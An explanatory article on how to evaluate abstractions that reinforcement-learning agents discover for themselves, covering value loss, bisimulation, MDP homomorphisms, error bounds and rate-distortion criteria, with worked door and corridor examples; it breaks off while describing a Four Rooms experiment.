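# How to judge whether an agent's self-discovered abstractions are good

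## What is an abstraction, and when has an agent found its own?

In artificial intelligence, an abstraction is a simplified description of a problem that an agent works with in place of the full one. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal, such as a robot, a game-playing program, or a person. *Abstraction and RL* (Abel, 2019) gives the example of someone tempted to throw a wine glass in a restaurant. They can predict that the glass will shatter, which is reason enough not to throw it. They don't need to predict how many shards will land where, which would be close to impossible. "The glass will shatter" is an abstraction because it treats a vast number of different physical outcomes as one.

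Most technical work on the subject is in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Programmers have often written an agent's abstractions by hand, but an agent can also learn for itself which situations to treat as alike, which routines of action to keep, and which symbols to plan with. These learned abstractions may be excellent or subtly wrong, and researchers have proposed many measures for telling the difference.

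### Why limited agents need abstractions

The case for abstraction starts from the limits on an agent's resources. Herbert Simon held that one must judge a decision relative to the information, computing power and time the agent had when it decided. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea, which Simon called bounded rationality, to present-day software agents. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues from physical limits that any real agent has finite memory, computation speed and capacity to exchange information with the world, so it cannot hold a one-to-one copy of the world and has to model it instead. This argument establishes that every agent must leave something out, but it gives little help in deciding what.

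A world described by four yes/no facts has 16 possible states, and one described by forty has more than a trillion. A robot with a camera faces far more than that. *On the necessity of abstraction* (Konidaris, 2019) argues that a general-purpose agent needs rich senses and fine motor control to be capable of many different tasks, but that many of those tasks are feasible only in a description that leaves out most of that detail.

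*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes a hiker walking back to camp. A fully detailed description treats standing five paces north of the bridge and standing four paces north of it as different states, and every tilt of the head as a separate action. Six abstract states, including the bridge and the camp, are enough for getting back. The smaller description saves time because the hiker has fewer futures to compare. It can also reduce the experience needed, since what the hiker learns at one spot applies to every spot in the same abstract state. Most worst-case guarantees in reinforcement learning, whether on computation or experience, get worse as the number of states grows.

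Abel also measured how much planning time a state abstraction saves. He ran value iteration on four simulated problems of growing size, with and without an abstraction. This standard planning algorithm sweeps repeatedly over all the states and updates an estimate of the reward to come from each. Planning time fell sharply in the two problems where many states could safely be merged, and less in the two where few could. The plans were equally good with and without the abstraction. However, the timings don't include the additional work an agent must do to discover its own abstraction.

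Agents built on language models run into the memory limit directly, because they usually keep the whole history of an episode in their text input and reread it before each action. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) replaced that history with a compact state, which a Python program updates after every step. An evolutionary search guided by a language model found the program. Across ten families of tasks in two text-based simulated worlds, the average input shrank by up to 71% in one world and up to 57% in the other. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% interval −1.8 to +5.3), so the agent did not need much of the history for these tasks. The paper requires a state to be both sufficient, meaning that the agent performs as well as before,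 and minimal, meaning that nothing more could be removed without hurting performance. Sufficiency alone is not enough, because the full history is sufficient by definition.

### The basic terms, and a door

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a decision problem using states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

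Here is a small one. An agent stands in front of a door, and four yes/no facts make up the state: whether the door is open, whether the agent holds the key, whether there is a person behind the door, and whether the wall is red. The facts are independent and each is as likely as not, which gives 16 equally likely states. The agent has four actions:

- *Fetch key* puts the key in the agent's hand, where it stays.
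- *Open* opens the door, but only if the agent holds the key.
- *Walk* takes the agent through the door if it is open, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.
- *Wait* makes any person behind the door leave.

Nothing else has any effect. Walking into a closed door does nothing, and the wall never changes colour. Neither the person nor the wall affects the reward, though the agent can influence the person but not the wall.

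A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one; for the door it is 0.9. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right]$$

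The best policy is to walk through the door if it is open, open it if it is closed and the agent has the key, and otherwise fetch the key. The value is therefore 1 when the door is open, 0.9 when it is closed and the agent has the key, since opening it takes one extra step, and 0.9² = 0.81 when the agent must also fetch the key.

A state abstraction is a function φ that maps detailed states to fewer abstract states, so that the agent treats states mapped together as the same. One way to group the 16 door states is this:

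| Abstract state | Door open | Key held | Person behind door | Wall red | Detailed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Way clear | yes | either | either | either | 8 |
| Ready to open | no | yes | either | either | 4 |
| Key needed | no | no | either | either | 4 |

The grouping ignores the person and the wall throughout. It also ignores the key once the door is open, because the key is no longer needed.

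Some groupings of states do not yield a well-behaved smaller problem. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which merging two states makes the result of an action depend on what came before. The same thing happens at the door if "ready to open" and "key needed" merge into a single state, "door closed". Whether the *open* action works then depends on whether the agent fetched the key earlier, which the abstract state no longer records. The abstract problem therefore lacks the Markov property, and no MDP over the two remaining states can be faithful to the original.

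Actions can be abstracted too. A skill, or option, is a reusable course of action with a condition for starting, a policy to follow and a condition for stopping. "Get through the door" is a skill that can start in any of the 16 states, follows the best policy above and stops on the far side. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, treats skills as abstract actions. They usually take many time steps, but the agent chooses among them as if each were a single move.

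A symbol is a name that a planner can reason with, and it stands for a set of low-level states or a distribution over them. Its grounding is the link between the name and those states. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), the symbol *on(book, table)* is true wherever on the table the book lies, so many different scenes share one description. Groundings can also be probabilistic. Konidaris describes a robot whose model of opening a cupboard includes one symbol for standing in front of the cupboard and another for the cupboard being open. Each symbol's grounding is a probability distribution over map locations, joint positions or depth-sensor readings.

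Some abstractions represent latent variables, which are quantities the agent does not observe directly but posits to explain patterns in its observations. For example, an agent that heard footsteps behind a door and saw a shadow under it could explain both by positing a person. Abel describes a class of problems with this structure, the Block MDPs of Du and colleagues, in which a small set of latent states generates rich observations, such as camera images, and each observation belongs to exactly one latent state. The agent's task is to infer the latent states from the images.

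Two quantities from information theory measure how much an abstraction keeps. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about it in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A yes/no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of 1 bit. The full door state consists of four such facts, all independent, so its entropy is 4 bits. The mutual information of X and Y, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. Learning that the door is open removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the full state and none about the colour of the wall.

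### Who chose the abstraction

AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself for about four hours, with no specialist knowledge of the game. But as Konidaris points out, people had written the description of the game that it used: an eight-by-eight array of squares, each empty or holding one of six types of piece in one of two colours, with the legal moves as its actions. A general-purpose robot in front of a real chessboard gets camera images and a set of motors. It would have to discover that two boards with different chess sets, in different light and from different angles, show the same position. Robots that planned also relied on people to describe the world for them. Konidaris says in Brown University (2018) that in demonstrations of multistep tasks, "a programmer has explicitly told the robot how to think about the world".

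Many systems fall between these cases. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) gives a robot ready-made skills but no symbols. The system invents a symbol when its current ones cannot account for the difference between a successful and a failed attempt at the same skill. But a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on broad data, proposes the symbol and gives it a human-readable name, so part of the robot's vocabulary still comes from people. In the work of Chittepu and colleagues, the search finds the state, but the researchers wrote the objective that scores it. Since people nearly always supply some part of the process, a workable rule is that an abstraction is the agent's own when experience, rather than a person, determined which states belong together.

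When an agent finds its own abstractions, we can no longer check them in the usual way, against a definition. If a programmer defines a symbol as "door open" and it comes out true with the door shut, anyone can find the bug by comparing the symbol with its definition. But nobody specified what a cluster of states that emerged from training should mean, so we can't call it correct or incorrect until someone chooses a criterion. Yang and colleagues criticize earlier work for this gap, because its systems invented symbols by rules of thumb and it remained unclear which formal properties the symbols should have.

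An agent can check its own abstractions only if it checks them against the right thing. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers an agent that chooses among candidate abstractions by how well each predicts its own labels, meaning the abstract states it assigns. A candidate that wrongly merges two states with different best actions can score higher than the true abstraction whatever policy the agent follows, and the agent cannot discover the error from the labels it generates by acting through that candidate. In an extreme version of the door example, an agent that gives all 16 states the same label will predict its next label perfectly for the whole episode, and will never learn from those predictions when to walk. The paper also analyses a remedy, which is to score each candidate by how well it predicts the value of actions, so that the labels are tied to reward. It proves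 a bound on the total reward that such an agent loses during learning, provided its candidates include the true abstraction.

### Two kinds of criterion

Reward is one of several criteria that measure what an abstraction lets the agent do. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) lists the common ones: how much reward the agent collects, how much experience it needs to reach a given level of performance, how well its performance carries over to new environments, and how little the results vary with the learning algorithm and its settings.

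Abel reduces his own version to three requirements. A good abstraction should be easy to find, make planning or learning faster, and still permit near-optimal behaviour. He then shows that any two of these are trivial to meet. Keeping every detail takes no effort and loses no reward, but it doesn't speed anything up. Grouping all states together is just as easy and makes planning instant, but it sacrifices reward. Grouping states by their best action gives a small problem with no loss of reward, but one has to solve the original problem first to know the best actions. The three-way grouping in the table above is an example of this last approach, with abstract states that correspond to *walk*, *open* and *fetch key*. It is easy to write down because the solution to the door problem is obvious, but an agent facing an unfamiliar problem doesn't know the best actions in advance.

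Other criteria concern the abstraction's form, or how it compares with what a different learner, or a person, would use. Echchahed and Castro include several about form, such as whether only a few features are active at a time (sparsity) and whether each part tracks one separate factor of the world (disentanglement). Comparisons with other learners or people can distinguish between abstractions that perform equally well. Suppose one agent stores two bits, "door open" and "key held", while another stores "door open" and whether exactly one of those two bits is true. Either pair can be worked out from the other, so the two agents have the same information, and a planner that looks up its actions in a table does equally well with both. But a person would find the second agent's memory harder to read.

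The measures also differ in what the tester has to know. To measure total reward, the tester only has to run the agent, although Echchahed and Castro warn that this is slow, gives results that vary a lot between runs, and depends partly on the learning algorithm. Testing whether a representation encodes a particular fact, for example by training a simple classifier to detect "key held" from it, requires the true answer for every test case. In the door example, the problem itself supplies the four facts. For a robot's camera images, someone has to supply them, so the test reflects that person's view of which facts there are.

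## Does the abstraction keep what the agent needs to plan well?

The most direct test of an abstraction is how much reward an agent has to give up by using it. This quantity is the value loss: the worst-case return given up, compared with the optimum, by the best policy that sees only abstract states. In the notation of Abel, it is

$$\min_{\pi_\phi}\;\max_{s}\;\left[V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\right]$$

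Here V* is the value of the best policy for the full problem, and π_φ ranges over the policies that choose actions from the abstract state alone. The maximum over starting states gives each policy's worst case, and the minimum corresponds to the policy whose worst case is least bad.

The three-way grouping of the door states has a value loss of zero. The coarser grouping with a single "door closed" state does worse, because the agent can't tell whether it has the key. If it always tries to open the door, it never gets through when it starts without the key and loses the full 0.81 available from that state, and if it always fetches the key, it never gets through at all. Its best policy is to choose between fetching and opening with equal probability at each step. The expected value is then 0.82 instead of 0.90 when it starts with the key, and 0.67 instead of 0.81 when it starts without, so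 the value loss is 0.14.

A small value loss is necessary for good behaviour, since an agent can't learn a policy that its abstraction can't represent. As Abel points out, it is not sufficient, because the agent may still miss a good policy that the abstraction can represent. To plan with an abstraction, the agent needs an abstract MDP, usually built by taking a weighted average of the rewards and transition probabilities of the grouped states. In the merged door example, if the states with and without the key count equally, *open* seems to work half the time, so the resulting plan is to keep trying the door. An agent without the key will try it forever, and loses 0.81 rather than 0.14.

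### Five classes of exact abstraction

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the existing kinds of state abstraction into five classes by what grouped states must have in common. Most classes use action values. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Q* is the same quantity when the agent acts optimally after taking action a.

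The table below lists the classes from finest to coarsest. Any grouping that meets one condition also meets the conditions beneath it, so a lower row allows at least as much merging. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman restate what each class guarantees for an agent that plans in the abstract MDP and for one that uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values from experience. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate for the abstract state and action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next abstract state.

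| Grouped states share | Planning in the abstract MDP | Q-learning on abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| The one-step model: rewards, and chances of moving to each group | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The action values of every policy | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The optimal action values | Optimal | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | May not converge, but its preferred actions are optimal |
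| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

The condition in the top row is bisimulation. In the second row, "every policy" must mean every policy that acts the same way in states that are grouped together. Otherwise, a policy that walked only beside red walls would give different values to states that are the same in every way that matters.

The door problem cannot distinguish the five classes, since all of them allow the three-way grouping and nothing coarser, but small changes to the problem can. If waiting beside a red wall carried a penalty of 0.1, the best actions and their values would stay the same, because no sensible agent waits. The two coarsest classes would therefore still allow three groups. But the value of *wait* would now depend on the wall, so the three finer classes would have to split every group by wall colour, giving six groups.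 The three extra groups would only record the penalty for an action that no sensible agent takes.

The finer classes differ less from one another. For example, one lever might lead to a room worth 0.5 whatever the agent does there, while another leads with equal probability to a room worth 1 or a room worth 0. Pulling either lever has the same value under every policy, but a bisimulation distinguishes them because they lead to different places. Similarly, two rooms might be equally good for an agent that acts well, but the agent can recover from mistakes in only one of them. The optimal action values are the same in the states leading to the two rooms, but a careless policy would do better in the state leading to the room where it can recover.

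The red wall example also suggests why Q-learning may not converge when grouped states share only the best action and its value. The agent has one estimate for waiting, but the true value of waiting differs between the merged states, so the estimate drifts with the mix of states the agent visits. This drift doesn't harm the final behaviour, because it affects only actions the agent should not take anyway. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning does converge if the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns.

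### Why grouping by best action can fail

The coarsest class goes wrong in this small problem. A robot stands in a hall between two corridors. The left corridor leads to a door with a reward of 1 and the right corridor to a door with a reward of 0.2, but the robot also earns 0.1 immediately for taking the right corridor. The action *Walk* takes the robot through a door and ends the episode. Any action that doesn't apply where the robot stands does nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, going left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

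The coarsest class allows merging the two doors because the best action at both is to walk. Averaging makes the merged door worth 0.6. In the abstract problem, going left is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and going right is worth 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64. The planner therefore sends the robot right, where it actually earns 0.28, which is 0.62 less than it would earn by going left.

A different weighting wouldn't help, because whatever value v the merged door receives, going left is estimated at 0.9v and going right at 0.1 + 0.9v. Q-learning gives the same wrong ranking, since it also has only one estimate for both doors. The abstraction can still represent the optimal policy, which is to go left in the hall and walk at a door, so its value loss is zero.

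This is why sources can seem to contradict each other about grouping states by best action. Abel's thesis gives such groupings a value loss of zero, but also cites a theorem by Li and colleagues that they do not always preserve the optimal policy. The value loss is zero because grouping by best action ensures that some abstract policy is optimal. The theorem is about the policy that planning in the abstract MDP returns. The two corridors are a counterexample to Abel's statement, made once, that this returned policy is guaranteed to be optimal in the full problem. The statement is true of the door, where grouping by best action happens to be a bisimulation.

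This distinction affects which algorithm to choose. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work with the coarsest class. Policy search tries whole policies and compares their returns, so it doesn't need a value for the merged door. In the hall, it would observe a return of 0.9 for one policy and 0.28 for the other, and keep the better one.

### From identical states to similar ones

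Exact conditions can fail because of very small differences. If opening the door worked with probability 0.99 beside a red wall and 1 beside any other, the two kinds of state would no longer be bisimilar, although the difference is negligible for most purposes. An agent that estimates probabilities from data will almost never get exactly equal estimates for two states.

Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes/no condition with a distance. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define this bisimulation metric as the solution d of an equation that compares two states s and u:

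$$d(s,u)=\max_a\Big(\big|R(s,a)-R(u,a)\big|+\gamma\,W_d\big(T_{s,a},\,T_{u,a}\big)\Big)$$

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second compares where the action leads. T_{s,a} is the distribution over next states after action a in state s, and W_d, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This defines d in terms of itself, but for γ below 1 the equation has exactly one solution. The distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar, and it is at least as large as the difference between their optimal values.

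Zurek and colleagues also interpret the metric as the value of a game between a challenger and a matcher, who start from a pair of states. The challenger picks an action in one state to try to expose a difference. The matcher takes the same action in the other state and pairs up the possible next states to keep the challenger's later gains as small as possible. The challenger collects the difference in reward, and play continues from the new pair, with later gains discounted.

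The open door and the closed door with the key in hand have optimal values of 1 and 0.9. The challenger first plays *walk*, which earns 1 and ends the episode at the open door, but earns nothing at the closed one. It then plays *open* and *walk* at the closed door and collects another 1, discounted to 0.81. The distance is therefore 1.81, which guarantees that the two values differ by at most that much. They differ by only 0.1, and no return in this problem exceeds 1, so the guarantee gives no information. The metric is this loose because the challenger may use any action, including ones that a good policy would avoid. Zurek and colleagues add that such metrics take a lot of computation because they consider every action, and that they exaggerate the differences that matter for judging or improving one given policy.

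The game also extends the metric to problems without discounting, such as reaching a goal with no deadline. With γ = 1, the equation above can have infinitely many solutions, but the game still has a single value. That value can be infinite, so Zurek and colleagues examine which structural properties of an MDP keep it finite. They prove that their metrics bound differences in total reward when those totals are finite.

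Agents that learn from images usually train a substitute for the metric instead of computing it. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) replaces the Wasserstein term with a loss for predicting dynamics from samples. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) proves that its metric bounds the difference between two states' values under one given policy, if the agent's reward predictions are right on average. These guarantees are weaker than the original because they depend on how well the training went, and because a bound for one policy doesn't limit the reward a better policy could earn.

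### When different actions do the same job

Bisimulation compares states action by action, so it misses symmetries. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden illustrate this in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* with a cross-shaped world that has a reward at the centre and four arms of six cells each. Going south from the tip of the northern arm brings the agent one cell closer to the reward, as does going north from the tip of the southern arm. But no two of the 25 states are bisimilar, because a different action leads towards the centre in each arm.

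An MDP homomorphism, introduced by Ravindran and Barto, relabels the actions as well as grouping the states. It consists of a map f from states to abstract states and, for each state s, a map g_s from actions to abstract actions, such that rewards match,

$$R(s,a)=R'\big(f(s),\,g_s(a)\big)$$

and the chances of moving to each group match in the same way. In the cross, g_s translates "south" in the northern arm and "north" in the southern arm into "towards the centre". Only the distance to the centre then matters, which leaves seven abstract states.

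Taylor and colleagues also turned this idea into a metric, which compares each action in one state with the best-matching action in the other. They proved that it still bounds the difference in optimal values and never exceeds the ordinary bisimulation metric. Their error bound for merging states within a given distance is twice that of the ordinary metric, so they halved the distance threshold in the experiment. Even so, the number of abstract states quickly fell to six or seven as they raised the threshold. With the ordinary metric, the first states to merge were neighbours, which can behave quite differently.

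This kind of symmetry is common outside toy worlds. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) gives the example of walking, where "advance the free leg" means moving the right leg when the left is planted, and the reverse on the next step. An abstraction that only groups states can't express this.

Homomorphisms usually require the abstract problem to be an MDP itself. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) argues that dropping this requirement can make the abstract problem much smaller. It can therefore be enough for the abstraction to keep the right values, even if it doesn't faithfully model the next abstract state.

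### A bound with numbers in it

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bounded the loss from planning with approximate groups. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that, for every action, grouped states have optimal action values within ε of each other. If the agent plans in the averaged abstract MDP and uses the resulting policy in the real problem, then from every state

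$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi}(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Unlike value loss, this is a guarantee about the policy that planning finds. The proof has three steps:

1. Averaging over a group shifts an action value by at most ε. The same error can recur at every later step, discounted each time, so abstract action values are off by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1−γ).
2. The planner may overrate the action it chooses by this amount and underrate the truly best action by the same amount. A single choice therefore costs at most 2ε/(1−γ).
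3. The agent may make such a choice at every step. Adding up the discounted costs contributes another factor of 1/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 1/(1−0.9) = 10. If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1−0.9)² = 2, a fifth of that maximum. If ε is 0.05, the bound equals the maximum return and guarantees nothing. This happens once ε reaches (1−γ)/2, so grouped states have to agree more closely when the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. At γ = 0.99, the limit on ε is 0.005, while returns can reach 100.

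The paper gives similar bounds for three other kinds of grouping. Two compare the relative sizes of action values, and the third requires rewards and transition probabilities to be within ε of each other. An agent can check the third without knowing any optimal values, but its bound is far weaker and grows with the number of states. Taïga and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof and improved the bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), as Abel records in his thesis. Even then, the bound for 100 abstract states and γ = 0.9 is about 18,000ε, so rewards and probabilities would have to agree to within about 0.0005 for it to guarantee anything.

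In practice, abstractions often do much better than the bound guarantees. Abel and colleagues tested grouping states by optimal action values on four small problems with γ = 0.95, where the bound guarantees nothing from ε = 0.025 upwards. On a ten-state chain, the agent kept its optimal behaviour as ε rose to 0.1. On a grid with mines, it stayed very close to optimal up to 0.2. In a taxi problem, the agent lost nothing until ε reached about 0.025, and then performance collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to the task's single goal, because the agent earns no reward once the abstraction loses a fact needed to deliver the passengers. On a randomly generated problem with 100 states, performance declined smoothly because many policies were near-optimal. At ε = 0, the abstraction didn't shrink that problem at all, because no two states had identical optimal action values.

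So unless ε is very small, we can't infer much about the real loss from its size. The bound assumes that every error leads the agent towards a worse choice at every step, which was far from true in the chain example. But the taxi example shows that a good result at one ε doesn't guarantee a good result at a slightly larger one.

### Results from 2026

Rosas derived an error bound with separate terms for learning and abstraction, and found near-optimal performance under heavy compression in several small tabular problems. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results on standard benchmarks.

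One method starts from a property of interest, such as the chance that an electric taxi runs out of battery. It computes this chance for every state, then looks for the smallest combinations of facts that guarantee the chance falls in a chosen range, such as "battery at least 1, and at the charging station's row and column". States that satisfy the same combinations form a group. One version repeats this for successive slices of the state space, which gives finer groups.

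The simpler version kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The finer version gave the best quality, tightly bounding the true value on 10 of the 14, but it produced good policies on only 5. The abstractions worked well when whole variables, or large parts of their range, did not affect the property. They worked badly on artificial models whose variables have little meaning and whose outcome depends on a single state, where the method sometimes found one cause and produced an abstraction with only two states.

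Schmidt and colleagues also compared ways to build the abstract model once the states are grouped. Averaging often gave nearly optimal policies, but it can underestimate or overestimate the chance of success. In their counterexample, the best achievable chance of reaching a target is 0.6. Merging two states lowers the apparent chance to 0.5, and merging a third state with them raises it to 1, because in the abstract model the agent can repeat one action until it succeeds.

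The alternative that did best treats the merged problem as a game in which an opponent decides which of the grouped states the agent is in. Solving the game once with a hostile opponent and once with a helpful one gives an interval that always contains the true value. For example, the chance of eventually getting through the door is 1 from every state. If "ready to open" and "key needed" are merged, a hostile opponent can always decide that the agent has no key, and a helpful one can always decide that it does, so the interval runs from 0 to 1. With the original three groups, both ends of the interval are 1. The bad merge therefore shows up in the width of the interval, whereas averaging would hide it.

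An abstraction can also be very useful without theoretical guarantees. In *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026) wrote logical rules that reduce a 20-block stacking task to six abstract states, such as "the next missing block is free and its tower is ready for it". The rules do not preserve the optimal policy, and Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge on them. The researchers ran each experiment 20 times and counted an episode as a success if it beat a simple baseline. Over the last 500 episodes, the median success rate was 97% with the abstraction and 0% without it. In three grid worlds with rooms, keys and doors, it was 100% with the abstraction and 2–4% without it. People wrote these abstractions, so the results don't show whether an agent could find them. They do show that failing a test of exactness is a poor reason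 to reject an abstraction when the full problem is too large to learn.

### Do these tests need the answer first?

Grouping states by their best action requires solving the problem first, and so do many of these tests. Value loss compares a policy with V*, and three of the five classes refer to optimal actions or optimal values. Jong and Stone write in slides on the automatic discovery of abstractions that "discovering structure is harder than learning policies". Abel and colleagues say that exact abstractions often require solving for optimal behaviour, "thereby defeating the purpose of abstraction", and their experiments solved each problem before grouping its states. Schmidt and colleagues also had to analyse the full model first, and some of their computations on larger models ran out of time after 12 hours.

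The objection holds against using these definitions to find abstractions in a new problem, but it is weaker against using them to judge abstractions. A researcher can solve a small test problem in full, let an agent discover its own abstraction of the problem without the solution, and then measure the value loss exactly. This tests the discovery method, though a method that works on small problems may not work on large ones.

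The time spent finding an abstraction can also be worthwhile if the agent uses it more than once. Jong and Stone propose discovering abstractions in easy domains and transferring them to hard ones, and Walsh and colleagues defend what they call "admittedly daunting discovery times" on similar grounds. Schmidt and colleagues tried a version of this by finding causes in small models and applying them to larger models of the same kind. The abstractions stayed small, and the resulting policies were close to optimal on several large models but much worse on others, sometimes as bad as a policy can be.

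Some tests don't need the solution. Bisimulation depends only on rewards and transition probabilities, and so does the interval from the game between agent and opponent, once the groups are given. But a learning agent usually has to estimate the rewards and probabilities too. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* points out that the standard bounds apply when an abstraction's quality is known, but in practice the agent has to estimate that quality from data.

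For a robot with a camera, a tester may have neither the solution nor the transition probabilities. The tester then has to run the agent and compare its return with that of an agent that uses the full description, as Chittepu and colleagues did with their compact states. This works only if the second agent performs well. In the 20-block task, the agent without the abstraction never succeeded, so beating it shows that the abstraction helped, but not how close the resulting policy is to the best one.

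## How much detail should it throw away?

An agent that keeps every detail has no value loss, so reward alone can't show whether an abstraction is larger than it needs to be. The simplest measure of size is the number of abstract states. In the door problem, the three-way grouping reduces 16 detailed states to 3. But a count gives the same weight to a state the agent meets constantly as to one it almost never meets.

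The rate, I(S;Z), is the number of bits the abstract state Z preserves about the detailed state S, and it depends on how often each group occurs. When every detailed state belongs to exactly one group, the rate equals the entropy of the groups. The three door groups have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the rate is 1.5 bits, compared with 4 bits for the full state. An agent could average 1.5 bits by storing "way clear" as 0, "ready to open" as 10 and "key needed" as 11. If it found the door open nine times out of ten, and had the key in half of the remaining cases, there would still be three groups, but the rate would fall to about 0.57 bits.

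Description length is the length of the rule that assigns detailed states to abstract ones. For the door, the rule is short: check whether the door is open, and if it isn't, check for the key. A random split of the 16 states into groups of 8, 4 and 4 has the same count and the same rate, but its rule is a table with 16 entries. With forty yes/no facts, such a table would have more than a trillion entries.

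### Trading bits against errors

Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, deals with compression that loses something. A distortion function d(s,z) gives the cost of representing state s by label z. If we tolerate an average distortion of D, the lowest possible rate is

$$R(D)=\min_{p(z|s)\,:\;\mathbb{E}[d(S,Z)]\le D} I(S;Z)$$

Here p(z|s) is the encoder, the probability that state s receives label z. To find points on this curve, one minimises

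$$I(S;Z)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[d(S,Z)]$$

The number β ≥ 0 sets how many bits one unit of distortion counts as. At β = 0, only brevity matters, so all states can share one label. As β grows, accuracy matters more.

Suppose that in the door problem all 16 states are equally likely, and the distortion is 1 if the label leads to anything but the best action and 0 otherwise. With a single group, the rate is zero, but the agent always walks and is wrong half the time, so the total (rate plus β times distortion) is 0.5β. The three-way grouping has a rate of 1.5 bits and is never wrong, so its total is 1.5. One group therefore has the lower total when β is below 3, and three groups have the lower total when β is above 3. Splitting the states only by whether the door is open gives a total of 1 + 0.25β, which is never the lowest. So as β increases, the best grouping can go directly from one group to three.

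The encoder can also be random. If the agent is allowed to be wrong a quarter of the time, any fixed grouping of the door states needs at least 0.81 bits, but a random encoder needs only 0.44.

All of this requires a distortion function, and it is often hard to write one down. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, replaced it with a second variable, Y, that the code should help to predict. If the signal is an image of a face, Y could be the person's name. If the signal is speech, Y could be the words spoken. The task is then to minimise

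$$I(S;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

The first term is the rate and the second is the number of bits the code keeps about Y, weighted by β. A distortion follows from this automatically. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

$$D_{KL}\big(p(y|s)\,\|\,p(y|z)\big)=\sum_y p(y|s)\log_2\frac{p(y|s)}{p(y|z)}$$

Merging two states loses no information about Y if they give the same prediction of Y. If Y is the best action, the three-way door grouping has a rate of 1.5 bits and keeps all 1.5 bits of information about Y. Recording the wall colour as well would raise the rate to 2.5 bits without improving the prediction. However, the bottleneck is harder to solve than the original problem. When the distortion function is given, the usual algorithm always converges to the best encoder, but Abel notes that the bottleneck version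 may stop at a local optimum.

### An expert's behaviour as the standard

Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, built state abstractions this way, with an expert's actions as Y. Ideally they would minimise the number of abstract states plus β times the value lost relative to the expert. What their algorithm works on is

$$H(Z)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot|\phi(s))\big)\Big]$$

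H(Z) is the rate because each state has exactly one label. The distribution ρ_E gives how often the expert visits each state, π_E(·|s) is the expert's mix of actions there, and π_φ(·|φ(s)) is the agent's mix in the corresponding abstract state. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first moves each state to the abstract state that best balances being common with having a policy close to the expert's behaviour in that state. It then sets each abstract state's policy to the expert's average behaviour within it.

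Abel connects this to reward with a lemma: if the average divergence between two policies is at most k, their average values differ by at most √(2k) times the largest possible value. The lemma fails because small errors compound. Suppose an expert earns 1 per step by staying put, while an imitator stays with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves for good and earns nothing more. The divergence is 0.15 bits, so the lemma implies a loss of at most 55% of the maximum value. But with γ = 0.99, the expert's value is 100 and the imitator's is about 8, a loss of 92%. A correct bound needs another factor that grows with the time horizon, so the case for this objective rests mainly on the experiments.

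The main experiment uses Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the top right. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips sideways otherwise. The expert follows the best policy but takes a random action 5% of the time.

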